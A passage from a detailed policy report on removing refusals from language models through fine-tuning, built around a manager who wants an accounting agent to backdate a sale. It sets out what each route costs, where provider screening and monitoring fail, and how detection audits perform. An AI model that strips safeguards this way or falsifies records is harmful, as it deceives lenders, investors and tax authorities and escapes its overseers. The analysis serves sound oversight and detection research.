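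O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering only on biology, so it is an inference that filtering cannot protect against ordinary false accounting. But they draw a similar distinction between precise knowledge and propensities, such as toxicity or attempting to comply with harmful requests. They examined models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models. In some earlier experiments, filtered models were easier to manipulate through prompts. One proposed explanation is that a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. If so, an accounting agent trained without any text about fraud might be worse at recognising a suspicious date.

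Some wrongdoing, such as hiding ownership through companies in several countries, does take rare knowledge, and filtering might make a model less useful for it. But filtering would also make the model less useful to honest users such as auditors and tax investigators, who need the same knowledge. The protection is uncertain too, because the biology experiments suggest that a model could use a specialist manual that somebody gave it.

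Resistance training is more promising in principle because it acts directly on the model's willingness to comply. As with RefusalGuard, it would cover false accounts only if the model refuses them through the same internal mechanism as other harmful requests. *TamperBench* does not test this, since it measures responses to harmful requests in general rather than the selective removal of refusals. Its results give little reason for optimism, because strong retraining removed even the refusals these defences were built to protect.

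Selective removal might also damage the agent in ways the manager doesn't want. Betley's experiment, in which training on insecure code led to misbehaviour elsewhere, suggests that an agent trained to falsify dates could become less trustworthy in other work, for example by inventing expenses or misleading the manager. This could discourage some firms, but a developer can't count on it as protection. *TamperBench* shows that somebody willing to search can often find a copy that complies and keeps most of its general ability.

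OpenAI's worst-case testing asked whether retraining could make a model dangerously capable. Falsifying records needs a different test, because any model good enough to keep accounts can already enter the wrong date. A developer could fine-tune copies of its model on harmless office work, such as invoice sorting, and measure how often they still refuse to falsify records. Publishing that figure would help honest customers choose a model and give dishonest ones almost no help. The developer could also check privately how much deliberate retraining it takes to remove that refusal, and whether it disappears sooner than other refusals.

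### What release reports say about modified copies

Developers report little about any of these protections. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. The documentation for six mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety, but only IBM's, for Granite 3.3, had a section on it. None mentioned resistance training or a staged release, and only OpenAI reported testing deliberately retrained copies. The other developers may have done such work without publishing it, but a firm choosing a model could not tell whether they had.

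Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers one of the more prominent open releases since then. Google DeepMind tested every size of the model without safety filters, which is sensible because anyone who downloads it can run it that way. The report describes minimal policy violations, large improvements over Gemma 3, and few unjustified refusals, but gives no refusal rates. Its results concern the model as released, and it describes no test of a retrained copy, even one retrained on harmless data.

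The policies it lists cover child sexual abuse, dangerous content, sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. A false accounting entry would count as dangerous content only under a broad reading, so minimal violations are weak evidence of whether Gemma 4 would agree to backdate a sale. The data filtering it describes removes personal information and reduces unsafe output. The description doesn't indicate that Google DeepMind tried to withhold whole areas of expert knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

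Google DeepMind leaves much of the remaining safety work to the firms that build on Gemma. It offers them guidance and safety tools, encourages them to monitor their applications, and says it is committed to monitoring how people use the model. It can presumably examine modified versions that people publish, but it cannot see an accounting agent running on a firm's own server. An invoice firm would learn more from a table showing Gemma's refusal rates before and after ordinary fine-tuning.

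### The case for releasing weights

Much of what researchers know about how models lose their refusals comes from open models. Fraser and colleagues could examine their retrained Llama and Mistral models directly, but could only guess why OpenAI's service gave safer results. Developing TRACE and RefusalGuard required access to the weights. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1 as a release that let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the best available. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study how missing knowledge affects a model's internals.

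Open weights also let users keep their data confidential. A clinic can train an assistant to write up therapy sessions without sending patients' words to a model developer. If the model refuses to discuss self-harm, the clinic can correct that itself. By contrast, the customer whose therapy assistant OpenAI rejected found no way to appeal. The same privacy also protects the manager with the January sale, and once the weights are public, the developer cannot limit it to the clinic.

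A firm that holds the weights also decides how long to keep a model. OpenAI's customers lose their tuned models when OpenAI retires the base models, but a firm can run a downloaded model for as long as it has suitable machines. If the firm has kept the exact version that posted a disputed entry, an auditor can give it the same request years later and see what it does. The provider of a closed model may have retired that version by then.

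Closed models also concentrate power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument about obedient AI workers applies both to a manager with a retrained agent and to the few providers that decide what every firm's agents will refuse. Open weights spread that control to more firms, including dishonest ones. Casper and colleagues favour a mixture of open and closed models, and consider it unclear how much extra risk open ones create.

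A developer may have a strong reason to withhold a model that knows more about biological weapons than any earlier open model. The reason is much weaker for falsifying financial accounts, because models that can post a sale under the wrong date are already public and nobody can recall them. A new release could still make accounting fraud worse if the model can run a whole accounts department, because earlier models needed people to check and finish their work, and those people might have objected.

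## Data, money, skill and model quality under each route

### Ten examples in 2023

*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford policy brief, reports that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20 in fees, weakened its safeguards. The figures come from 2023 experiments by Qi and others, which also found that ordinary fine-tuning could weaken safeguards by accident. Ten examples had the same effect on Llama 2, which anyone could download. Both models then complied with most harmful requests, including kinds that the examples had not covered.

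Henderson and colleagues concluded that wherever a provider sold fine-tuning, removing a closed model's refusals was as easy and cheap as removing an open model's. They also pointed out that OpenAI and Meta had spent heavily on safeguards that a customer could undo for very little money.

These figures are out of date. Microsoft announced its checks in May 2024, and OpenAI now blocks tuned models that fail its own checks. OpenAI is also closing its service and has scheduled tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to shut down on 23 October 2026. The amount of data was never the obstacle, though. OpenAI still accepts a file of ten examples and reports improvements on ordinary tasks with 50 to 100.

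The later checks have made it harder, but not impossible, to remove refusals through commercial fine-tuning services. In 2025, Egler and colleagues made eight harmful models through OpenAI's service, all of which got past the existing checks. Henderson and colleagues had expected closed models to become easier to protect because providers can inspect their customers' data, though this would reduce privacy.

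The $0.20 also bought only a crude result, a model that complied with many kinds of harmful request. The manager with the January sale wants selective removal, which takes more examples and more testing, and nobody appears to have published what it costs. The $0.20 also covered only the change to the model, and a firm that holds the weights will spend much more on using the model afterwards.

### What screening adds to the price

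Training fees at a closed provider are still small. OpenAI bills supervised fine-tuning by the number of tokens in the training data, according to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, and reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini cost $100 an hour. The price-comparison site Costbench lists $25 per million training tokens in *OpenAI Fine-tuning vs Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing*. At that price, if the invoice firm's 600 examples average 500 tokens each and the training makes three passes through them, the job uses 900,000 tokens and costs $22.50.

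Preparing the file costs far more. Costbench puts data preparation for an OpenAI job at $2,000, though this is a rough guess because the work varies so much. A rejected job is therefore costly even when, as at Microsoft, the customer pays nothing for the failed training run, because staff have to find the fault with little help from the error message, rewrite the examples and submit the file again.

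A firm trying to remove a refusal the provider wants to keep can't predict whether its model will pass the provider's check, because neither OpenAI nor Microsoft publishes its thresholds. The provider could still withdraw a model that passes if it later notices how the firm uses it. The firm also submits the job through a named account. If the same account runs its customer service and coding tools, a suspension would harm the firm much more than the failed job would.

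Honest customers face these risks too, but at a much lower rate if the checks work. If an account is worth $100,000 to a firm and the provider suspends every customer it flags, the expected loss from a harmful job is about $56,000, because the auditing agent's measured detection rate is 56 per cent. Its false positive rate is 1 per cent, so the expected loss from a harmless job is $1,000. Human review before suspension would reduce the second figure.

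### Changing an open model and running it

When a firm self-hosts, changing the model is again the cheap part. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips at $47.76 an hour in most regions, or $1,146 a day. A firm might need several attempts, or a larger server for training than for running the finished model, and still spend only a few thousand dollars.

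The finished model then has to stay in memory while anyone is using it. The hardware this takes depends on the number of weights and how precisely the operator stores them. Two bytes per weight is standard in training, but many operators run models at one byte or half a byte per weight, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

| Model | Number of weights | Memory for the weights | Rented hardware | Rent for a year of continuous use |
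|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 59 GB, at half a byte each | One H100 | $45,000 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 753 GB, at one byte each | Eight H200s | $418,000 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB, at half a byte each | Sixteen B200s | $1.73 million |

The yearly rents are the hourly prices multiplied by 8,760 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs two servers because one with eight B200s has 1,440 GB of memory, according to AWS, and that memory must hold the text being processed as well as the model. GLM-5.3 fits more easily on one server with eight H200s, which has 1,128 GB. A firm that could rent that server only during a 50-hour working week would pay about $124,000 a year instead of $418,000.

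AWS is an expensive place to rent GPUs. It raised its GPU reservation prices by about 20 per cent on 1 July, the second increase of the year, and planned to revise them again in October (Converge Digest, *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations*, 2026). Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks 75 providers, puts the median for the newest chips at $5.45 an hour in November 2026, less than half of AWS's $12.36 for one B200. But the index's group of newest chips includes one made for gaming computers, which probably lowers the median.

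Buying a server is cheaper than renting one for a firm that will run a model all year. IntuitionLabs cites estimates of $320,000 to $420,000 for a server with eight H200s, about as much as renting from AWS continuously for nine to twelve months. The firm would also have to pay for electricity, repairs and space for the server.

A single firm also pays more per token because its hardware is mostly idle. If the accounting agent reads and writes 5 million tokens a day, renting the GLM-5.3 server for a year costs $229 per million tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* estimates $0.33 per million tokens for a large operator that owns its chips and runs a one-trillion-weight Kimi model at moderate speed. The models and chips are different, and an owner's costs are lower than a renter's price, but most of the gap arises because a large operator keeps its machines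 busy with many customers' requests.

Costbench suggests a salary of $150,000 to $250,000 for a specialist in this work. A firm with a data team may already employ one. For a small firm, the salary alone could exceed the cost of renting all the machines it needs.

### How managed training lowers the skill needed

Managed training removes most of the hardware work, and the customer pays by the token. The table uses November 2026 prices from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, and the last column applies them to the invoice firm's 900,000 tokens.

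| Model trained through Tinker | Price per million training tokens | Cost of the example job |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $32.00 | $28.80 |
| GLM-5.3 | $14.58 | $13.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $4.98 | $4.48 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $0.74 | $0.66 |

Retraining an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights costs about as much as OpenAI's service. Together AI, another host, charges similar prices. Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026) lists $2.90 per million tokens for training an adapter on a model with 70 to 100 billion weights, and between $3 and $100 for some of the larger model families.

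Customers pay a premium for convenience when the model is small. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates that Tinker costs roughly two to four times as much as the raw computing time for a small model that a firm could train itself. Huynh writes for Beam, a company that sells computing time, so the comparison favors his employer. The premium hardly matters on a job that costs a few dollars.

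Early users say Tinker reduces the skill required. VentureBeat quotes Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, as saying that he probably would not have attempted his project without Tinker because training across several machines had always been a barrier. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated that Tinker removes about 90 per cent of the infrastructure trouble and leaves the user about 90 per cent of the control over the training method. Both are specialists who praised Tinker at its launch, when it was still in private testing. Tinker spared them the hardware work, but they still had to write a training program, and many accounts departments have nobody who can write one.

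Services such as Crusoe's need less skill because the customer doesn't have to write a program. Since December 2025, any firm has been able to use Tinker without joining a test, and Tinker added its first model with a trillion weights that same month, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

A firm that uses a managed training service must still decide who will run the resulting model. Tinker customers can download what they have trained, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*. Thinking Machines' own service for running models is in beta and covers only its Inkling models, so a firm that retrained Kimi might have to take the adapter to another host. Costbench lists a price of $4,700 a month, or $56,400 a year, for a dedicated machine that runs a tuned model at Together AI, with the host managing the servers. Morph, which also sells AI services, advises customers to rent whole clusters only if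 they have engineers to run them and enough work to keep the chips busy.

Hosts can also spare the firm a search for hardware. In early 2026, renters found high prices and almost no available machines, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. A firm might then have waited weeks for its own server, while a managed job used a machine the host already had.

### Which route gives the better model

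Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. This suggests that a firm loses a little quality by moving to open weights.

A firm that fine-tunes a closed model can't use the provider's best one, and at OpenAI it is limited to the GPT-4.1 family.

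| Model | Who can retrain it | Released | Epoch score | Epoch's range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI's remaining customers; Microsoft's customers | April 2025 | 137.6 | 135.1–142.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anyone | August 2025 | 140.8 | 135.3–148.0 |
| GPT-5 | Microsoft's customers with gated access | August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Anyone | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
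| GPT-5.5 | Not offered by OpenAI's fine-tuning service | April 2026 | 158.2 | 155.4–165.8 |

The unscreened route now gives a better model than OpenAI's service. Kimi K2.6 is 14 points ahead of GPT-4.1, almost twice the usual gap between open and closed models, and their uncertainty ranges do not overlap. Even gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single rented chip, does about as well as GPT-4.1. Microsoft offers some customers GPT-5, which is about level with Kimi K2.6, but only for reinforcement fine-tuning.

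Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the discussion site LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Kimi K2.6 trails GPT-5.5 by 6.6 points. If the true difference were twice that, Kimi's score would fall to about 145, still well above GPT-4.1. A longer lag wouldn't put Kimi behind GPT-4.1 either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a seven-month lag on a visual test about assembling IKEA furniture, and GPT-4.1 was a year old when Kimi K2.6 came out.

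NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, four to seven months behind closed models, and estimated that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch's earlier estimate of the gap was three months, or about 7 points, so the two organisations disagree about whether open models are catching up.

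Epoch's May scores do not include the open models that a firm would probably choose in late 2026. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, on a test of financial research. This is only one test, and a model that does good research may not be careful at bookkeeping, but the result suggests that open models have kept up with closed ones in the kind of work an accounts department does.

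Removing Kimi's refusals clumsily could also damage the model and reduce its lead over GPT-4.1, although fine-tuning GPT-4.1 carries the same risk.

The answer also depends on which model the firm uses now. If its accounting agent runs on a tuned GPT-4.1, a current open model is more capable. If the agent runs on the newest closed model, untuned and with its refusals intact, moving to open weights means using a model that is several months behind.

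### The four arrangements compared

| | Closed provider's fine-tuning service | Relaxation that the provider approves and trains itself | Managed training | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | At least 10 examples at OpenAI; 50 advised | None, but a case for approval | Similar | Similar |
| Training cost | About $23 for the example job | Provider does the training | Under $1 to $29 for the example job | About $1,100 a day for eight H200s |
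| Running cost | Fees for use, plus hourly hosting at Microsoft | Same as the ordinary model at Amazon | About $56,000 a year for a dedicated machine | $45,000 to $1.73 million a year in continuous rent |
| Staff skill | Preparing a file | Applying and meeting security conditions | Preparing a file or writing a training program | Training and running a model on servers |
| Delay | About an hour for a small job that passes | Depends on approval | Little wait for hardware | Up to weeks when hardware is scarce |
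| Model quality | GPT-4.1 at OpenAI; up to GPT-5 at Microsoft | Often a recent closed model | Current open models | Current open models |

Provider-approved relaxation is the best option for a firm whose work qualifies, because the firm can get a recent model without a training file or servers. The manager with the January sale can't get approval at any price, so his firm has to choose between a commercial fine-tuning service, whose checks might catch it, and open weights, which are more trouble to use.

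### When screening only moves the firm

Screening changes the price of each route. In an example with invented figures, removing a refusal is worth $50,000 to a firm. Using a closed provider costs $5,000, and the provider has a 50 per cent chance of catching the job. If it does, the firm loses $100,000, which includes the benefit it had hoped for and the disruption from losing its account. Self-hosting costs $30,000, and the firm also loses some quality by giving up its present model.

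| | Screened service | Self-hosting, small loss of quality | Self-hosting, larger loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Expected loss if caught | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost quality | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Total cost | 55 | 40 | 55 |
| Worth doing for a benefit of 50? | No | Yes | No |

If the loss of quality is small, the firm leaves the provider and removes the refusal on its own machines. Screening has then only moved the removal to a place where nobody tests the model. If the loss is larger, the drawbacks of both routes outweigh the benefit, and the firm keeps the refusal.

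In general, if *V* is the benefit, *c* the price of the service, *d* the chance of being caught, *L* the loss that follows, *h* the cost of self-hosting and *q* the lost quality, the firm goes ahead when

V > min(c + d·L, h + q).

Better detection has no further effect once self-hosting is cheaper. In the case with a small loss of quality, the firm leaves the provider when the chance of being caught passes 35 per cent, since 5 + 0.35 × 100 = 40. Raising that chance from 50 to 90 per cent would not change its choice. For a firm that would lose 500 with its account, the threshold is 7 per cent.

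Screening still deters some firms in this case. It raises the value above which a firm would go ahead with removal from 5 to 40, so a firm that values removal at 20 gives up. The firms that switch routes have the most to gain, and they may also be the ones that would do the most harm.

How realistic the invented costs are depends on the model. A budget of $30,000 would rent one H100, which is enough to run gpt-oss-120b, for about eight months, but it would cover less than a month of running GLM-5.3 on eight H200s. A firm that already pays for a closed model would save those fees by moving, so only the difference should count as the cost of moving. The quality figure can also be negative. If the firm's agent runs on a tuned GPT-4.1, switching to Kimi K2.6 might bring a quality gain worth 10, reducing the cost of self-hosting from 40 to 20.

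Managed training weakens deterrence further. If a host cut the direct cost from 30 to 10, the total cost to the firm with the larger loss of quality would fall to 35, and that firm would go ahead. Checks by hosts that train open-weight models could raise the cost again, but only to the cost of self-hosting, because a determined firm could still rent a server and train the model itself.

OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning affects these firms as a very strict check would: it ends the cheap route, and those that want refusals removed badly enough move to open weights. A provider that offered fine-tuning of its newest model with strong checks would have more influence, because honest customers would have a reason to stay and a firm that left to avoid the checks would give up a better model.

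### Why many firms would stay

Most firms don't compare the routes this carefully, and the effort of moving to self-hosted weights can be enough to deter a casual attempt even when the calculation favours it. The manager with the January sale might pay $23 for a fine-tuning job on an account the firm already has, but he is unlikely to hire an engineer and rent a server for one false entry. If the provider blocks the job, he may post the sale by hand or drop the idea.

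Other firms have invested heavily in one provider. Microsoft says that hundreds of customers have processed trillions of tokens with tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI reported in an older post that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. A firm that uses such a model builds software and staff habits around it, and signs contracts about where its data may go. If replacing these would cost 15, the cost of self-hosting in the first case rises from 40 to 55, and the firm stays with its provider.

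Some firms also can't use the best open models. *The best Chinese open-weight models*, from Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, describes organisations that avoid Qwen and other Chinese models because of branding or compliance rules. It dates from late 2025, when no American or European open model matched the best Chinese ones. The choice has since widened, and PYMNTS reports that the French company Mistral has released the weights of its Large 4. But a firm that can't use Kimi or GLM still has fewer strong models to choose from, and its loss of quality may be closer to 25 than 10.

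These are good reasons to expect screening to stop many attempts, but nobody has measured how many. Microsoft's and OpenAI's customer numbers show that firms would lose something by leaving, but they don't measure how many firms ever wanted to remove a refusal. Providers could learn more by counting how many customers later corrected a blocked job, gave up or closed their accounts, though they couldn't see what those who left did next.

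Lock-in is also weakening at OpenAI, because customers will have to rebuild their agents on something else once their tuned models shut down. A firm that has to pay for a move anyway can treat the cost of leaving as already spent. In the example, that takes out the 15 for leaving and brings self-hosting back down to 40.

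## Who can find out, and which rules apply

Once a firm moves its accounting agent from a provider's service to its own machines, outsiders can learn about the training file, the retrained model and the agent's daily requests only if the firm agrees, an employee talks or the law compels disclosure.

### Who could look, and who is known to

A company that stores a training file may not read it, so the table lists both the outside companies that could see each item and the checks they are known to make.

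| Arrangement | Training file | Retrained model | Live requests | Known checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fine-tuning service | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Screens the file, tests the model, monitors use |
| OpenAI model tuned in Microsoft's Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Tests the model and filters content; the evidence for file screening is older |
| Relaxation that the provider approves and trains itself | No customer file | Provider | Provider | Reviews the applicant; some programmes also monitor use |
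| Managed training on Tinker | Thinking Machines | Thinking Machines | Thinking Machines, while the model runs there | None that its terms require |
| Self-hosting | Nobody by default | Nobody by default | Nobody by default | None |

Inside the firm, whoever prepares the training file knows what it teaches, and that may be only one person. With a closed provider's service, the manager with the January sale could write the examples and upload them himself. If the firm self-hosts, no provider can notice the job, but an engineer or two will know about it. Managed training needs fewer engineers, and the host doesn't have to look at the file, so the fewest people may know about a job done this way.

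By default, auditors, customers and regulators can't see whether a firm has removed a model's refusals. An auditor can ask how the agent works and test it, but needs the firm's cooperation to learn the agent's history. A customer sees only an invoice, and a regulator would normally need a reason to open an inquiry.

A firm that rents its servers leaves a record with the cloud company of who rented the machine and for how long. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and keep records for regulators, much as banks do. Such records would help an investigator who already suspected a firm, but they would not distinguish the manager's job from ordinary work, because renting a server for a day to sort invoices produces the same bill.

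### How OpenAI monitors live use

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company uses classifiers to sort requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

An organisation can also attach an identifier to each of its users, such as a scrambled version of an email address. OpenAI recommends this but does not require it. Identifiers let OpenAI delay one user's answer while it runs more checks, or block that user without cutting off everyone else. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an identifier, so someone flagged by mistake could remain blocked. The organisation can match a blocked identifier to an employee and ask that person about the requests.

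OpenAI currently names only suspicious biological or chemical activity as a ground for blocking individual users, though it warns that its criteria may change. It has separate guidance for cybersecurity. It does not mention fraud or false records.

Live monitoring could still catch things that a test before deployment cannot, because it covers the agent's actual work. If a request contains an invoice dated 9 January and an instruction to enter it under 30 December, a classifier could detect the mismatch. It would also flag honest accountants who move a cost into the period it belongs to, so it would be better to send its flags to the firm's own auditor than to block the requests.

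It is unclear whether this procedure covers a fine-tuned accounting agent. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-5, but its fine-tuning service offers only the GPT-4.1 family. The company says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, so a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 probably has some oversight, but its published description of warnings and lost access is about newer models.

### What Tinker's operator may inspect

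Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) give the company the right, "but not the obligation", to monitor what customers do on Tinker. Its software or staff may review training data, prompts and the model's answers. The company can remove content and suspend customers who break its rules, which prohibit fraudulent, false or deceptive uses of the service.

Those rules do not mention refusals. The manager's training file would break them because of what he wants the agent to do. A firm could train its agent to stop refusing to correct mistyped dates without breaking them, if the underlying model's licence allowed the change. Customers must obey that licence, but Thinking Machines is not a party to it and accepts no responsibility for enforcing it.

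Thinking Machines cannot see how a customer uses a model after downloading it. When a customer leaves on ordinary terms, the company tries to keep the customer's content available for 30 days and may then delete it. A year later, an investigator who traced a false entry to a Tinker job might find that the training file no longer existed.

Other terms make it less likely that the public would hear of a breach. The company keeps customers' confidential data sets secret, and if a court orders it to disclose one, it must warn the customer first where the law allows. Disputes go to confidential arbitration. These are common commercial terms, and an invoice firm would want most of them, but they mean a suspended customer's case would probably stay private.

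The terms also bar customers from uploading health or financial information whose distribution the law restricts. A clinic that wants to fine-tune a model on therapy notes would probably have to self-host, and no outside company would then have the right to inspect what it does.

### Evidence on the firm's own machines

A self-hosted retraining job leaves files behind, which may include a training set, a log of the run, a bill for the server, and messages between the manager and the engineer. The firm can use these to show an auditor exactly what it changed, but if it deletes them, the auditor has only the model itself and what the firm's staff remember.

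The auditor could compare the agent's weights with the ones the developer published. The quickest way is to compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if even one weight does. If the hashes match, nobody has altered the file. A mismatch doesn't prove that someone removed the model's refusals. Messenger (2026) points out in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* that firms often convert a model to another format or store its weights less precisely, which also changes the hash. The invoice firm's harmless fine-tuning would change it too.

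A behavioural test is more useful because it shows what the agent will do. The auditor could give the agent ten requests for false dates, then give the same ten to the developer's original model, which anyone can download. If the original refuses nine requests and the firm's agent refuses two, someone has probably changed the agent, by accident or on purpose. If neither refuses any, the original model had no refusals for the firm to remove on these requests.

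Such a test covers only the model that the firm provides that day. To establish which weights the firm was using when the model posted an entry eleven months earlier, the auditor needs records made at the time or someone who remembers.

### Recognising a modified model

Researchers have tried to detect removed refusals from a model's internal activity. Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, gives a model 16 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. He does this for each of three safety concepts. Safety training tends to push the model's internal responses to the two groups apart, and he measures the distance as

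separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless requests along the line that joins the two groups, and σ is the typical spread within a group. A low value suggests that the model has little safety training left.

The scan takes less than a minute, but it classified only 10 of 14 small models correctly when Messenger set the thresholds for each model using only the others. It worked best on models that had never had safety training or had had it removed by crude methods. One modified model fulfilled 97 per cent of harmful requests, yet its internal activity looked normal even compared with a trusted original. Messenger concludes that this kind of scan cannot detect such a change.

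Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, did better by also looking at the weights. His audit needs the suspect model and a trusted copy of the original. From internal activity, it estimates how much of the original's separation between harmful and harmless requests remains. From the weights, it measures how concentrated the change is, using

E = s₁² / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …),

where each s is the size of the change in one independent direction and s₁ is the largest. If somebody has made a narrow edit to a model, E is close to 1. When training has changed the weights in many directions, it is much lower. The audit averages E over several matrices and combines it with the measure of internal activity.

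Hurtado tested the audit on 57 public models that would answer harmful requests after someone had removed their refusals, and on 37 models with harmless modifications. The audit caught 53 of the 57 and wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the harmless ones. On model families left out when he set the threshold, it caught 90 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 11 per cent. On the same models, Messenger's scan caught 35 per cent without a trusted original and 42 per cent with one.

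A false positive rate of 14 per cent is far too high to justify automatic accusations. If 1 in 100 of the models an auditor examines has lost its refusals, only about 6 per cent of the flags will be correct. The auditor could easily flag the invoice firm by mistake, because training a rank-16 adapter changes each matrix in at most 16 directions. E is then at least 1/16, and may be much higher, even if the adapter has learned only invoice categories. Hurtado therefore recommends that a flag lead to a review, not a rejection.

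He also found that an owner with full control of a model can defeat the audit, and that the audit is worthless if the reference copy is not genuine. Developers could help with the second problem by publishing signed hashes of their models, so that an auditor can check the reference copy without relying on the firm's word.

Removing only some refusals would probably be harder to detect with either method. Both researchers studied models that had lost their refusals broadly, and both looked for general differences between harmful and harmless requests. An accounting agent might look intact because it still reacts strongly to a question about explosives, even though it will enter any date the manager asks for.

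An examiner who can only put questions to a model may still be able to tell which model it came from. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong in a consistent and unusual way. The method puts 40 of these to the suspect model, each with the options in four different orders, and counts how many of the 160 answers repeat the original's mistakes. Across 770 pairs of public models, it detected 87.8 per cent of related pairs with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The method from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) detected 19.4 per cent in the same comparison. Much of the difference came from the format in which the models received the questions. When every model received them in the same plain format, the best older method detected 81.6 per cent of related pairs and Stemma detected 89.8 per cent.

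A developer would have to establish that a firm's agent descends from its own model before complaining about a broken licence, and Stemma could show this. It does not show whether the agent has lost any refusals, because a properly licensed invoice sorter built on the same model would make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing enforcement on a score alone. They tested models with up to 14 billion weights, far smaller than a firm would probably choose now.

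An examiner can also detect that a model has changed without knowing how it changed. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts that a model is almost equally likely to answer with either of two first words. When the usual randomness is turned down, a tiny change in the weights can shift the model towards one of them. The examiner records the answers, repeats the prompts later and compares the results. Chauvin and colleagues tested 131 commercial services from 34 providers and found suitable prompts for most of the services. If a service also returns the probability of each token, the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) can detect a single step of fine-tuning.

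An auditor could record the accounting agent's answers during one year's audit and repeat the prompts at the next. If the answers differed and the firm said that nothing had changed, the auditor could ask it to explain the difference. The difference wouldn't prove retraining, because new hardware or software can also change the answers.

| Method | What the examiner needs | What it can show | Reported performance |
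|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger's scan | The model's weights | Broad loss of safety training | 10 of 14 models classified correctly |
| Hurtado's audit | The weights and a trusted original | Broad removal of refusals | 93% caught, 14% false positives |
| Stemma, by Zhang and colleagues | The suspect's answers; token probabilities from the original | Descent from a known model | 87.8% caught, 1% false positives |
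| Change detection by Chauvin and colleagues | Answers from before and after | That something has changed | About as accurate as methods that need token probabilities |

### What licences forbid

Thinking Machines Lab trains other developers' models and also publishes its own weights. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, dated 15 July 2026, prohibits attempts to "circumvent, disable, or remove measures implemented in the Model Materials". The same sentence goes on to mention conduct and content that the policy bans, and it is unclear whether this limits the whole prohibition. The policy may forbid a firm from removing any refusal, or only from removing one in order to do something the policy bans.

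The firm whose agent refuses to correct mistyped dates would break the policy by removing those refusals under the strict reading, but not under the looser one. The manager with the January sale is in breach under both, because the policy separately bans content designed to deceive or defraud. Thinking Machines could settle this for honest customers by stating that they may remove refusals of permitted requests.

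Many open-weight models come with fewer conditions. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, both standard software licences that do not limit what a user can train a model to do. OpenAI adds a short usage policy that requires users to obey the law. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who passes on modified files to mark them as changed, but this does not apply to a firm that keeps its model to itself. A firm that wanted to avoid a ban on removing refusals could therefore choose one of these models.

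Thinking Machines' policy also requires firms that offer a product built on its models to tell users about known material risks, and a missing refusal could count as one. But a false ledger is most likely to harm lenders, investors and the tax authority, who do not use the agent and so would not receive the warning.

The policy gives the developer no right to inspect a firm's copy of the model, and provides only an email address for reporting incidents. Suppose the manager's firm retrained one of these models and ran it on a private server. If the firm published the modified weights or let outsiders use the agent, the developer could test the model. If the agent worked only on an internal ledger, the developer would have to learn of the change from a member of staff, documents disclosed in a lawsuit, or an investigation that began with the firm's accounts, and by then the firm would have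 more serious problems than a breach of the licence.

### What the EU requires of a firm that retrains a model

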